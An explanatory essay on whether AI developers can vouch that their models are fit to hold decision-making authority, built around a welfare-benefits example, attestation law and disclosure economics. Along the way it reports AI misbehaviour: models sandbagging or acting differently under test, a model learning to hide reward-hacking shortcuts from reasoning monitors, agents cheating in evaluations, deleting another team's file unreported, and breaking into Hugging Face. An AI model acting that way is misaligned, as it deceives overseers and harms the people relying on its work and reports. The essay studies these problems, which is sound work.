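# Can AI developers vouch that their own systems are fit to hold authority?

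## What a developer claims when it vouches for an AI system

Self-attestation is a formal statement that a company makes about its own product or conduct so that other people can rely on it. In *Self Declaration and Attestation*, a presentation from the US standards agency NIST, Merkel (2021) described such declarations by suppliers as by far the most common way to show that products on the world market meet their requirements.

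AI developers now publish similar statements about their models. What they need to cover has changed as customers have moved from asking models questions to letting them make decisions, such as who receives a payment. Before an organisation hands over such a decision, someone has to say that the model is fit to make it. The company that built the model knows the most about it but also gains the most from a favourable answer, and people disagree about how much its word should count.

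### Authority and fitness

Authority means the power to make or carry out decisions that bind or affect others without a person approving each one. Fitness means being reliable, honest and correctable enough for a stated grant of authority. A model that is fit to sort an agency's mail may therefore not be fit to refuse people money.

Suppose that a welfare agency receives a million claims for income support each year. A frontier developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, offers the agency a model that checks each application against tax and employment records and works out whether the applicant qualifies. The European Union's AI Act treats such systems as high-risk. *Recital 58* of the Act (reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu) explains that people who apply for public assistance typically depend on it and are in a vulnerable position in relation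 to the authority that grants it.

The agency can give the model more or less authority over those claims.

| Step | What the model does with a claim | Who can stop a wrong refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Advising | Recommends payment or refusal to a case officer, who decides | The case officer, before the claimant hears anything |
| Acting subject to veto | Issues a decision that takes effect after five days unless an officer blocks it | The case officer, if he or she looks in time |
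| Acting alone within limits | Decides routine claims below a set sum and passes the rest to staff | The claimant, by appealing, or staff who later check a sample |
| Holding power that is hard to take back | Decides every claim, after the agency has let its case officers go | Nobody quickly, because switching the model off also stops the payments |

On a strict reading, authority begins at the veto step, because an officer still approves every decision while the model only advises. In practice, advice can determine much of the outcome. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported in November that Britain's Department for Work and Pensions was testing a model that selects benefit claims for review, with staff making all the decisions. The European Commission's examples of high-risk systems include tools that only flag applications for a human investigator,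 because a flag exposes the applicant to further scrutiny, delay or suspension. The Commission exempts a tool that summarises medical reports for an officer who must still review the relevant information. Its test is how much the output influences the decision, regardless of who formally makes it.

The veto step works only if someone actually reviews the decisions. An officer with 400 pending decisions in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) raise the same worry about "meaningless rubber stamping" by users whose only job is to approve.

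Engineers have long graded automation by level. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to Sheridan and Verplank, who set out ten levels for operating undersea machines remotely. Feng and colleagues use five, named for the user's remaining role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. They also argue that autonomy is a design decision separate from capability, so even a very capable model can be limited to giving advice. A high test score is therefore not enough for the agency to choose a level.

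Their scale differs from the one in the table in two ways. First, it measures how involved the user is. Here the user is the agency, but the claimant has the most at stake. Second, even at the highest level, where the user is only an observer, the user keeps an emergency off-switch. An agency that has dismissed its case officers may have such a switch but no staff to take over the cases if it uses it.

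In 2020, South Africa introduced an automated vetting system to identify who was eligible for a relief grant. According to Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), the High Court found the system unconstitutional and invalid, and the government has appealed.

### Four statements a developer might sign

NIST's *Attestation* defines an attestation as an assertion, based on a decision following review, that something has fulfilled specified requirements. Under the international standard that Merkel describes, a supplier's declaration must identify the issuer, the object, the requirements and the person who signs. For the benefits model, the issuer and the object are easy to name, but the requirement is harder because a developer might sign any of four different statements.

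The most modest claim is that the developer ran certain tests and obtained certain results, which can be true even if the tests were poor. Developers usually publish the results in a system card, the report that accompanies a model and covers its tests, risks and safeguards, but most of the evidence stays in their own records. To confirm the claim, an outsider would need to see the logs and know that the developer tested the same model that it supplied. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, count this among the main difficulties in verifying evaluations, and suggest secure hardware that could confirm that the code and weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) are the same in testing as in use.

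A developer makes a stronger claim when it signs a statement that the model lacks a specific capability, such as the ability to break into the agency's payment database. Tests may show that the model failed to do this with the prompts, tools and time the testers gave it. To establish that the model cannot do it, the developer must also show that the testers tried as hard as a determined user would and that the model performed to the best of its ability. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, expect more capable systems to be more likely to perform below their ability for strategic reasons.

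The developer also claims that the model has no hidden aims, meaning that it pursues only the goal it appears to serve. If training happened to reward the benefits model for keeping total payments low, for example, the model might refuse doubtful claims too readily and give respectable reasons each time. Developers rely heavily on behavioural evaluation, which tests a model by what it outputs or does, without examining its internal workings. But a model may be able to tell that it is being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness, and this may change how it behaves. A model that is honest only under test can therefore produce the same results as one that is honest throughout. To tell them apart, a developer needs other evidence, perhaps from the model's internal workings or from situations that the model cannot distinguish from real use. Scher and Thiergart warned in 2024 that the science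 of evaluations was at an early stage, and that evaluations might still be unable to establish many important properties even if engineers solved the problems of security and of testing the right model.

The broadest claim is that the model is fit for this role. It draws on all the evidence so far and also depends on the particular claimants, records and appeals process. *Independent Evaluations* (2024), by the NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, says auditors should ask whether a system is "fit for purpose in its intended, likely, or actual deployment context".

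Even reliability alone is hard to establish by testing. Suppose the developer tests the model on 3,000 past claims that the agency should have paid, and the model refuses none of them. If the true rate of wrongful refusal is *p*, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting that equal to 5 per cent gives *p* of roughly 3/*n*, which here is 0.1 per cent. The result is therefore compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with one wrongful refusal per thousand valid claims. If 600,000 of the agency's million claims are valid, that could mean 600 people a year. The calculation also assumes that future claims resemble the old ones and that the model behaves in use as it did under test.

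Whether 600 is too many depends on how quickly appeals correct mistakes and how well the agency performs now. In the United States, Blake reports in *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* that the national food-assistance programme had a payment error rate of 10.62 per cent in the 2025 fiscal year, counting both underpayments and overpayments. Most states with rates of 6 per cent or more will eventually have to pay part of the cost of benefits, and some have bought AI tools that flag problem cases. One financial executive told Blake that stricter verification could also cut spending by making benefits harder for eligible people to obtain. A model might therefore lower the official error rate and still serve claimants badly. The developer can measure errors, but the agency or the legislature has to decide which ones matter most.

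The four statements are ordered by evidence, but they do not strictly imply one another. For example, a model could have a dangerous capability but no hidden aims. The proof needed also depends on the model's role. If the model only advises, a careful officer can catch some of what the tests missed. At the highest level of authority, no such check remains, so the developer's evidence must be sufficient on its own. The developer would naturally present that evidence in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

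### The developer, the auditor and the state

A developer that signs any of these statements about its own model is making a self-attestation. In an outside audit, someone else examines the developer's records and systems and reports on whether its claims are accurate. A government licence permits a use of the model that would otherwise be unlawful. Officials decide whether to grant the licence, though they may rely on the developer's documents or an auditor's report.

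Brundage and colleagues describe a trade-off between access and independence. Company statements may benefit from substantial inside access but lack the credibility of statements free of conflicts of interest, while outside assessors often lack the access they need to judge the risk. The digital-rights organisation CDT (2025) similarly rates self-assessment low on independence but credits it with direct access to the system. Independence is a matter of degree. Merkel points out that third-party certifiers have no stake in the sale but have a financial interest in the certification work.

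The EU has providers of benefits systems assess their own systems without any outside body, according to the European Commission's *Article 43* as worded before a 2026 amendment. The provider checks its quality management, compares the technical documentation with the legal requirements, and confirms that the design process and the plans for later monitoring match that documentation, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex VI*. Under the European Commission's *Article 47*, the provider then signs a declaration that the system meets the requirements, keeps the declaration for ten years, and assumes responsibility for compliance. These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but FPF (2026) gives the new date as 2 December 2027.

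The provider that signs may not be the frontier developer. A smaller firm could build the benefits system on a model it bought from another company, and would then be vouching for a model whose training it never saw. Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit of such a firm would be fully credible only if someone had also audited the underlying model.

Any of these assurances can also go out of date. Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body issue certificates setting the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. A new tool or working environment could invalidate a certificate. The EU Act also requires a new assessment after a substantial modification. If the developer updates the benefits model in March, a statement it signed in January may describe a model that no longer decides claims.

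### When to believe an attestation

An attestation deserves belief when the speaker knows whether it is true, has reason to tell the truth, and would be caught and penalized for a falsehood. An AI developer may meet one of these conditions and fail another.

The developer knows far more about the system than the customer does, because it has the training data, the unpublished test results and the engineers. Economists call this an information asymmetry, a situation in which one party knows facts that the other needs and cannot readily obtain. But the developer may still know too little to vouch for the system. It knows whether it ran a test, but it may have no way of knowing whether the model has hidden aims. The agency also knows some of what bears on fitness better than the developer does, since it knows its claimants.

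The developer has a reason to be candid because it wants to keep its customers, but wanting the contract gives it a reason not to be. It may also feel a race incentive, the pressure to release a system or declare it ready sooner because a rival may do so first. A statement against interest, one that harms the interests of whoever makes it, is more believable for that reason. If the developer warned the agency that its model mishandles applicants with irregular earnings, and lost part of the sale as a result, the agency would have little cause to doubt the warning.

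Some false statements would come out and others might not. Wrongful refusals surface when claimants appeal, but a person who is ill or short of money may never do so, and a system's hidden aim could go unnoticed for years. The penalty for a false statement depends on the law, and legislators often include a good-faith exception, which protects a developer that made the statement honestly and reasonably. The meaning of "reasonably" then determines how much checking the developer must do before it signs. A penalty can give a company a reason to tell the truth and to look harder, but it can't help the company find out what no available method can show.

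People who disagree about developers' attestations often disagree about which of these conditions is weakest. Developers and their trade associations tend to favour relying on the developer's word because of what the developer knows. The US Chamber of Commerce and the software group BSA were among those who told the NTIA that internal assessment was more advanced than external assessment. Auditors, engineers and many civil-society groups would discount the developer's word because the developer has a stake in the outcome. The engineering association IEEE told the NTIA that letting developers certify their own software is "a clear conflict of interest", and NTIA's *AI System Evaluations* records frustration with decades of self-regulation in technology. Many legislators and liability lawyers think that penalties can make an interested party's word worth having. California's legislature took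 up this idea in SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. Some safety researchers would refuse the attestation altogether, at least for hidden aims and for the higher grants of authority, because they think nobody can yet support the claim. These positions overlap. Brundage and colleagues, for example, distrust companies that assess themselves but still want audits to complement internal safety work.

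The laws these camps argue over mostly don't require developers to vouch that a system is fit to hold authority. Legislators regulating frontier developers have concentrated on catastrophic risks, such as help with weapons or large-scale cyberattacks. The EU declaration for benefits systems is closer to the daily work of a benefits office, but the provider declares only that the system complies with a list of requirements. A developer could truthfully give both assurances about a model without settling whether an agency should let it refuse a claim without an officer's review.

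## The case for relying on the developer: what only the builder knows

If the welfare agency tested the finished benefits model itself instead of relying on the developer's word, it would not know how the developer trained the model, what went wrong during development or how the model behaved inside the company. People who favour relying on the developer argue that any judgement of fitness has to draw on facts that only the builder holds, so it makes sense to have the builder state them and take responsibility for them.

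### What the developer holds

In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to let four outside organisations assess its models from inside the company, and listed the kinds of material they might need, none of which customers normally see. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the list: model checkpoints (copies saved at intervals during training), source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems, technical documentation, and discussions with the engineers and researchers who did the work.

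Much of what only the developer knows bears on whether a system is fit to hold authority. With the weights, the developer can train the model further or examine its internal activity, and so learn what it could do beyond its usual behavior. The training records include what the developer rewarded, so they could show why a benefits model had learned to keep payments low. Developers can also test versions of a model without safeguards. A released model may not attack a payment database because it has learned to refuse such requests, and only the version without safeguards would show whether it has the skill.

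The developer also has records of failed tests and near misses, such as a forbidden action that a monitor blocked. An agency would particularly want to see these records, because they indicate how the model goes wrong. It can't easily ask for them, since it doesn't know the incidents happened.

The developer can also draw on logs of the model's work inside the company. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) discuss models that carry out "privileged tasks", meaning work that materially shapes the developer's own research or infrastructure. They want developers to disclose what proportion of changes to their training systems a human expert reviews. A model that makes such a change without review is exercising authority, much as a benefits model does when it refuses a claim that no officer has seen. Some developers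 may therefore already have a record of how their models behave with authority, although in a very different job.

### What each level of access lets an examiner find

Outsiders can still learn a good deal, depending on what the developer lets them use.

| What the examiner can use | What the examiner can find | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | How often the model errs or cheats on the examiner's tasks | Why it did so, and whether it behaves the same way outside a test |
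| Full written reasoning and versions without safeguards | Plans that the model writes down, and abilities that refusals normally hide | Anything that influences the model but never appears in its reasoning |
| Weights and internal activity | Internal signs that the model recognises a test, and abilities that further training brings out | How the behaviour arose during training |
| Training records, internal logs and staff | When a behaviour first appeared, what the developer rewarded, and what happened in internal use | Anything that the developer never measured or recorded |

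Tests that look only at outputs can separate good models from bad ones. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes a tracker from the safety firm Gray Swan, which put models through 25 scenarios that gave them a chance to cheat. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8 per cent of the time, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8 per cent. One agent, asked to free up space in shared storage, deleted a file that another team was using and didn't report it. A customer choosing between suppliers would want to know this, and the supplier with the worse score might not volunteer it. But these results don't show what in Google's training led to the cheating, or whether Astra behaves as well in situations that don't resemble a test.

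Sometimes outsiders notice a change that only the developer can properly measure. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) reports that safety researchers think OpenAI's Astra does less of its reasoning in visible text. In a 2025 paper, OpenAI's chief scientist and co-authors had asked developers to report such changes.

Even deep access to a finished model can come too late to catch a problem. In July 2026 OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), tests of the final checkpoint could not have caught that problem because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests models for covert misbehaviour, adds that many risks depend as much on the company as on the model, such as whether the company's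 monitors cover every internal use. It wants outside evaluators to have the same access as employees.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recounts that several developers committed to something like this in September 2026. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sets out a plan for six of its staff to spend four months inside OpenAI. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week onsite review of whether OpenAI's own alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation.

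The terms of Apollo's pilot support the case for relying on the developer, because they show that even an audit from inside the company depends partly on what the company will confirm. According to the terms that Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo may not publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. The company also decides how much the auditors see. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* that Apollo's head of research complained that OpenAI had reduced the scope to "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called that a mischaracterisation.

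### A training run that only Google could see

An episode at Google shows more clearly what a builder can know. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it partly to catch misbehaviour. During training, a model receives a score for each attempt at a task. It may find a shortcut that earns the score without properly doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. Developers can discourage this by penalising attempts that look like shortcuts.

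In one small run that was not part of any production model, Google accidentally applied such a penalty to the model's written reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) announced the company's safety findings in October. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes the run in a short passage, which Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, a set of posts on the forum LessWrong.

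During training, terms related to hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features of its solutions that go with reward hacking became 26 per cent more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 per cent to 36.4 per cent. Google's staff could have concluded that the penalty was working if they had judged only by the words in the model's reasoning.

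Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and left about 11 unmentioned. If the number of shortcuts grew in line with the telltale features, the model would take 126 at the end and leave about 46 unmentioned. By this rough calculation, a monitor that relied on the model's reasoning would miss about four times as many shortcuts at the end as at the start.

Google also looked at a comparable run in which the penalty no longer covered the reasoning. In that run, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts at roughly the same rate throughout, which suggests that penalizing the reasoning caused the silence in the other run.

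An outsider could hardly have seen any of this, because no customer used the model and nobody outside could test it. An examiner would have needed the model's reasoning and solutions from different points in training, the second run for comparison, and the knowledge that the penalty covered the reasoning. If the same mistake had affected a benefits model on sale, the agency's testers would have seen only the finished version. That version might treat every gap in a claimant's tax record as undeclared income, and give a plausible reason for each refusal without mentioning the gap.

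The episode is better evidence of what developers know than of how candid they are. Google published its own mistake, but the run was small, no product depended on it, and the result supported the company's policy of not penalising what a model writes in its reasoning. Outsiders also cannot know whether Google left other runs that went wrong out of the report.

### "Trust but verify"

California has built its policy on frontier AI around this difference in knowledge. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains the reasoning behind the state's law, SB 53. Policymakers face what the report calls an evidence dilemma. AI changes so quickly that early rules may entrench policies that don't work, but delay could leave society exposed to serious harm. The law is meant to produce the evidence that later rules will need.

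Companies have much of the technical expertise, so the law leaves it to them to design and carry out their own risk management and to disclose the evidence behind it. Government bodies have the power to verify the companies' claims. Ziosi and colleagues think this arrangement combines flexibility with independent accountability. A legislature that wrote the test procedures itself would know less than the companies about which tests were worth running, and would have to revise the procedures as models changed.

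The state therefore trusts companies to choose the methods but doesn't let them make the final judgment on the results. This arrangement depends on how well officials can check those results. Ziosi and colleagues say that California still needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents. Until it does, the state will have to trust much of what companies report.

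SB 53 is about catastrophic risk, so a welfare agency would learn little about wrongful refusals from the evidence it produces. But the agency could use the same method. It could ask the developer to propose tests of the benefits model and publish the results, and then choose someone to inspect the logs.

### Why a seller might reveal bad news

Companies may have a reason to disclose unflattering evidence even if nobody forces them to. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that, under certain conditions, a seller will reveal even mediocre news because buyers would assume something worse if the seller stayed silent. Economists call this unravelling.

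Suppose a benefits model could be worth $1 million, $2 million, $3 million, $4 million or $5 million a year to the agency, with each value equally likely. The developer's test logs prove which value is correct, and the agency knows the developer has them. The agency pays whatever it expects the model to be worth.

If every developer kept quiet, the agency would pay the average value, $3 million. Developers whose models were worth $4 million or $5 million would gain by opening their logs. The agency would then know that any silent developer's model was worth at most $3 million, and would offer the average of the remaining three values, $2 million. The developer with the $3 million model would now gain by disclosing. That would lower the offer to $1.5 million, so the developer with the $2 million model would also disclose. Only the developer with the $1 million model would gain nothing by opening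 its logs, and the agency could infer that model's value from its silence.

If this result held for AI, an agency could rely on developers to volunteer what they know. But it depends on several conditions that AI developers often don't meet.

One condition is that the evidence must be verifiable, so that a developer can withhold it but can't fake it. Test results come close if an outsider can check them against the logs, but no log could prove a statement that the model has no hidden aims. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders may be unable to confirm a report on internal use without access to the models and systems involved, so a developer could understate the risks. A developer that can safely offer false reassurance has no need to stay silent.

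Disclosure must also do little harm. A developer that describes its monitors in detail may help someone evade them. One that reveals how much computing power it has moved to internal research may push its rivals to move theirs too. A developer with something to hide can give the same reasons for saying nothing, and the agency may not be able to tell it from an honest one. Reporting privately to a regulator or auditor reduces these risks, but the agency then has to rely on what the regulator or auditor passes on.

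In the example, everyone also agrees on what counts as good news, because a model worth more is better. With AI, the same fact can please one audience and alarm another. A model's great skill at breaking into computer systems may worry a government but attract a customer who wants to test its own defences. A benefits model that reduces total spending may appeal to a finance ministry, but claimants would want to know whom it had turned away.

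The buyer also has to notice what a developer's report leaves out. Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon is more than 90 pages long, and a benefits office is unlikely to spot a missing test in a document of that length unless it already has a list of the tests to expect.

The condition that fits AI worst is that the buyer must know the seller has the evidence. In 1985, Ronald Dye worked out what happens when the buyer doesn't know this. Suppose 100 developers are spread evenly over the same five values, but only 50 of them ran the decisive test. The other 50 have nothing to disclose, and the agency can't tell the two groups apart.

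Developers that ran the test disclose their results if their models are worth $3 million or more. The ten with $1 million models and the ten with $2 million models stay silent, as do the 50 that have no results. The 20 concealed models are worth $30 million in total and the 50 untested ones $150 million, so the agency offers each of the 70 silent developers the average of that $180 million, about $2.57 million. A developer that knows its model is worth $1 million can therefore get more than twice that amount by staying silent.

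If 90 of the 100 had run the test, developers would gain much less by staying silent. Only the 18 developers with $1 million models would hide their results, and the agency would offer about $1.71 million for a silent developer's model. So the agency benefits from learning which tests a developer has run, even before it sees any results.

Outsiders usually don't know that about AI developers. They may not even know whether anyone has a test good enough to tell if a model has hidden aims. Naming the claims in advance helps. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four that a developer should be able to make about whether its model subverts the people controlling it: training gave it no incentive to do so, strong tests found no tendency to do so, it never tried during internal use, and someone would detect the reasoning if it did. If OpenAI declines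 to attest to something Apollo heard from OpenAI's employees, Apollo may say so publicly. Readers would then know that the company was asked and refused.

### A list of what to disclose

Charnock and colleagues have drawn up a similar list for models at work inside the companies that built them. It covers the models' capabilities, their uses, the safety measures around them and the rules that govern them. They would ask developers first for four things:

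- which worrying behaviours they monitor, and how they plan to respond
- how the internal models' capabilities differ from those of the public ones
- what safety measures are in place
- what share of changes to the training systems a human expert reviews, and by what methods

Developers would report whenever their use of the models changed significantly, and at least every 90 days. They would publish a summary and give the sensitive details to regulators or trusted outsiders.

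Charnock and colleagues think that developers have only weak incentives to mislead in such reports, because regulators can use a published statement against them if it later proves false. This deterrent works best for claims that events are likely to test. They also recognise that pressure to publish could discourage developers from examining their own practices too closely. In Dye's terms, a developer that never runs the test can truthfully say it has nothing to disclose. A list of questions therefore helps more if the developer also has to say which tests it chose not to run.

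Their list is designed for risks from AI research inside the companies, so the answers would not give the welfare agency a rate of wrongful refusals. But the agency could easily adapt some of the questions, such as how long the model had worked without supervision, how many of its decisions somebody had reviewed, and how staff discovered the mistakes.

### When the builder is surprised

The best objection to this is that builders often fail to predict what their own models will do. They may have the records and still not understand them. Google did not intend to train a model to take shortcuts silently. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro was unusually good at controlling what appears in its written reasoning, and that nobody noticed at release because the benchmark that measures this didn't exist yet. At Anthropic, a researcher from the evaluation organisation METR spent three weeks attacking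 part of the system that monitors the company's internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

Theory about how training shapes a model's traits is also limited. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), whose co-authors include researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, notes that discussion of why certain traits become more common as a model trains has so far relied mostly on qualitative arguments, and it offers a way to measure the causes. A developer can't simply calculate from its records whether its training produced a model with hidden aims.

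Supporters of relying on the developer can reply that the developer still knows more than anyone else. Google's staff found the silent shortcuts because they had the reasoning, the solutions and a second run to compare. METR's researcher found the weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring after the company gave him access. An outsider investigating the benefits model would start by asking the developer for its material.

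That is a good reason to ask the developer first, but it doesn't settle how much of the answer to believe. Judging only by what the developer knows, the agency could reasonably accept the developer's account of its tests but treat its opinion of the model's aims as no more than an informed guess.

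## The case for discounting the developer's word: money, rivalry and judging one's own cause

The company that knows most about the benefits model also makes money if the agency adopts it. Lawyers have distrusted people in that position for centuries, and economists have worked out how much a listener can learn from someone who wants a particular answer.

### Judging one's own cause

An old legal maxim holds that nobody should be judge in their own cause. Vermeule (2012), in *Contra Nemo Iudex in Sua Causa*, finds its classic statement in the law code of the emperor Justinian. An older Roman code seems to have derived it from a rule against testifying for oneself. Thomas Hobbes defended the principle on the grounds that people presumably act for their own benefit and that, even if one party could judge fairly, the other would have an equal right to judge. In Dr Bonham's Case, in 1610, an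 English court held that a college of physicians with the power to punish unlicensed doctors could not be both judge and party.

A developer that vouches for its own model is closer to a witness than a judge, because the agency still makes the decision. But if the agency accepts the developer's statement without checking it, the developer has in effect decided the matter. EU law partly allows this by letting providers of benefits systems assess their own compliance.

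Vermeule, a law professor at Harvard, considers the maxim a misleading half-truth, because public law routinely breaks it, often for good reasons. One reason is cost. In local tennis tournaments, players commonly call their own lines until the final rounds, because a referee on every court would be too expensive. Another is expertise. When a party asks an American federal judge to step aside for bias, that judge rules on the request, partly because a second judge would not know the case. In *Withrow v. Larkin*, the US Supreme Court allowed a state medical board to investigate doctors and then rule on the charges, an arrangement much like the one in Bonham's Case.

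Sometimes nobody impartial is available to decide. *The Rule of Necessity* (Bayer, 2007) quotes a court's formula for such situations: "where all are disqualified, none are disqualified." American judges, for example, rule on laws that set judges' pay, although all of them have a stake in the result.

Vermeule concludes that pointing out a conflict of interest is never enough. The objector must also ask whether anyone could avoid the conflict, and whether avoiding it would do more good than harm.

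The agency can avoid some, but not all, of the conflict of interest over the benefits model. Its managers may want to cut spending, and an auditor may want the developer's business again next year. Still, these parties want different things, so a mistake that suits one may not suit the others. An outside review might cost more than the mistakes would if the model only sorts mail, but it is much easier to justify if the model can refuse people money.

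The developer's expertise is a reason to consider its evidence, but the agency can do that without letting the developer decide. Unlike a developer whose statement nobody checks, the judges in Vermeule's example usually face some review, because a higher court can overturn a judge's refusal to step aside, though it seldom examines the refusal closely.

### What a conflict of interest shows

In 2001 the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a novice could reasonably choose between two experts who disagree about something the novice can't judge. He listed five kinds of evidence:

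- the experts' arguments, including how well each one answers the other
- whether other experts agree with them
- how people qualified to assess experts rate them, which includes their formal credentials
- their interests and biases
- their track records

The welfare agency would be such a novice if the developer called its model fit and an outside auditor disagreed. Goldman thought that if only one expert has a reason to lie, a novice with nothing else to go on should trust the other more. He also noted that experts' interests are often among the easier things for a novice to find out. The agency can see who profits from the sale even if it can't follow an argument about training methods.

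An interest can distort an honest opinion too. Goldman cited a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of the studies sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. Companies may have paid for studies of drugs that already looked promising, so the gap doesn't prove that anyone lied or that the companies' studies were wrong. But because their studies so rarely reached an unfavourable conclusion, a reader could learn little from another favourable one.

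To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose half the models offered to the agency are fit for the job. A disinterested assessor approves 90 per cent of the fit models and, by mistake, 20 per cent of the unfit ones. Its approval raises the chance that a model is fit from 50 to 82 per cent. A developer approves 99 per cent of its fit models but also 80 per cent of its unfit ones, so its approval raises the chance only to 55 per cent.

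But if the developer says that its own model is unfit, there is a 95 per cent chance that it is right, compared with 89 per cent for the disinterested assessor. The agency should therefore heavily discount the developer's claim that a model is fit, but take very seriously its claim that a model is unfit.

A developer's conflict of interest does not show that its favourable statements are false or that its critics are right. Guerrero (2016) points out in *Living with Ignorance* that lacking good grounds to trust an expert's sincerity is different from having good grounds to distrust it. A critic that is a rival supplier may have an equally strong motive to find fault.

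Goldman worried more about a bias shared by a whole field, because a novice could then learn little even from widespread agreement. For example, if most auditors learned their methods from developers and depend on them for access, a second audit may add less than the agency expects.

He thought track records might be a novice's best evidence. Few people can predict an eclipse, but anyone in the right place at the right time can see whether the prediction came true. The agency could likewise check a promised rate of wrongful refusals against the results of appeals, though it may never be able to check a claim about hidden aims. Whether developers' earlier statements proved true is therefore a separate question from their motives, and may matter more.

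### How much "ready" can tell the agency

The argument that sellers will reveal even mediocre news assumes that they have evidence they can withhold but can't fake. For some claims about a model, the developer has no such evidence, only its word. Economists call a message cheap talk if it costs nothing to send, commits nobody to anything and can't be verified. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out what happens when a better-informed sender uses such messages to influence a receiver who wants something slightly different.

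In a simple example, each model has a fitness between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, and only the developer knows the figure. The agency wants to grant authority equal to the model's fitness. The developer always wants 0.1 more, and this gap is its bias. Each side's loss is the square of the difference between the authority granted and the amount it wanted.

The agency can't rely on an exact figure from this developer. If it took reports at face value, a developer with a model at 0.5 would report 0.6. If it then subtracted 0.1 from every report, the developer would report 0.7.

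A developer can honestly make a vague statement in cases where it couldn't honestly make an exact one. Suppose it says "not ready" for any model below 0.3 and "ready" for any model above. The agency grants 0.15, the middle of the lower range, when it hears "not ready", and 0.65, the middle of the upper range, when it hears "ready".

A developer with a model at 0.2 would like a grant of 0.3. Saying "ready" would get it 0.65, far more authority than it wants, so it truthfully says "not ready" and gets 0.15, which is closer. At 0.3 the developer would like 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both grants, so it has no preference between the two answers. Above 0.3 it prefers to say "ready".

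If the bias is *b*, the cutoff between the two messages is 1/2 − 2*b*. In the lecture notes *Cheap Talk*, Dean (2017) derives a limit on how finely the sender can report. In this example, *n* different messages are possible only if 2*bn*(*n* − 1) is less than 1.

| Developer's bias | Most messages the agency can believe | Where the dividing lines fall |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No limit | The developer can report the exact figure |
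| 0.05 | Three | 0.13 and 0.47 |
| 0.1 | Two | 0.3 |
| 0.2 | Two | 0.1 |
| 0.25 or more | One | Nowhere, so the agency learns nothing |

If the developer and the agency wanted the same thing and used only two words, the line between them would fall at 0.5. With a bias of 0.1, the developer calls 70 per cent of models "ready". A model with a fitness of 0.35 would then receive 0.65, almost twice the authority it is fit for. Listening to the developer still reduces the agency's typical error (the root mean square) from 0.29 to 0.18. With a bias of 0.2, the developer calls 90 per cent of models ready. At 0.25 it would call every model ready, and the agency would learn nothing by asking.

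The developer loses as well. Rasmusen notes that when a receiver ignores a sender because of a known bias, both end up worse off than if the sender had to tell the truth. With a bias of 0.25, the agency grants every model 0.5, even one with a fitness of 0.95. A developer that expects to build good models therefore has a reason to want its claims checked.

Nobody can measure a real developer's bias on this scale, and fitness for authority is not a single number. The calculation also assumes that lying has no consequences, so penalties, audits or the hope of another contract could make the developer's word more informative. An agency that is told only that a model is "ready" should still ask which models the developer would have called unready.

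### Racing to be first

A developer's bias depends partly on how much money is at stake. If a company is worth $1 trillion, a 1 per cent fall in its share price wipes out $10 billion. If investors expect customers to hand more decisions to AI, an announcement that a leading model isn't ready could cost shareholders much more than the loss of any single contract.

Rivals add to the pressure. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. It then chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins.

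The winner's project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise ends in disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. At zero enmity, a team values a rival's success as much as its own, and at an enmity of 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

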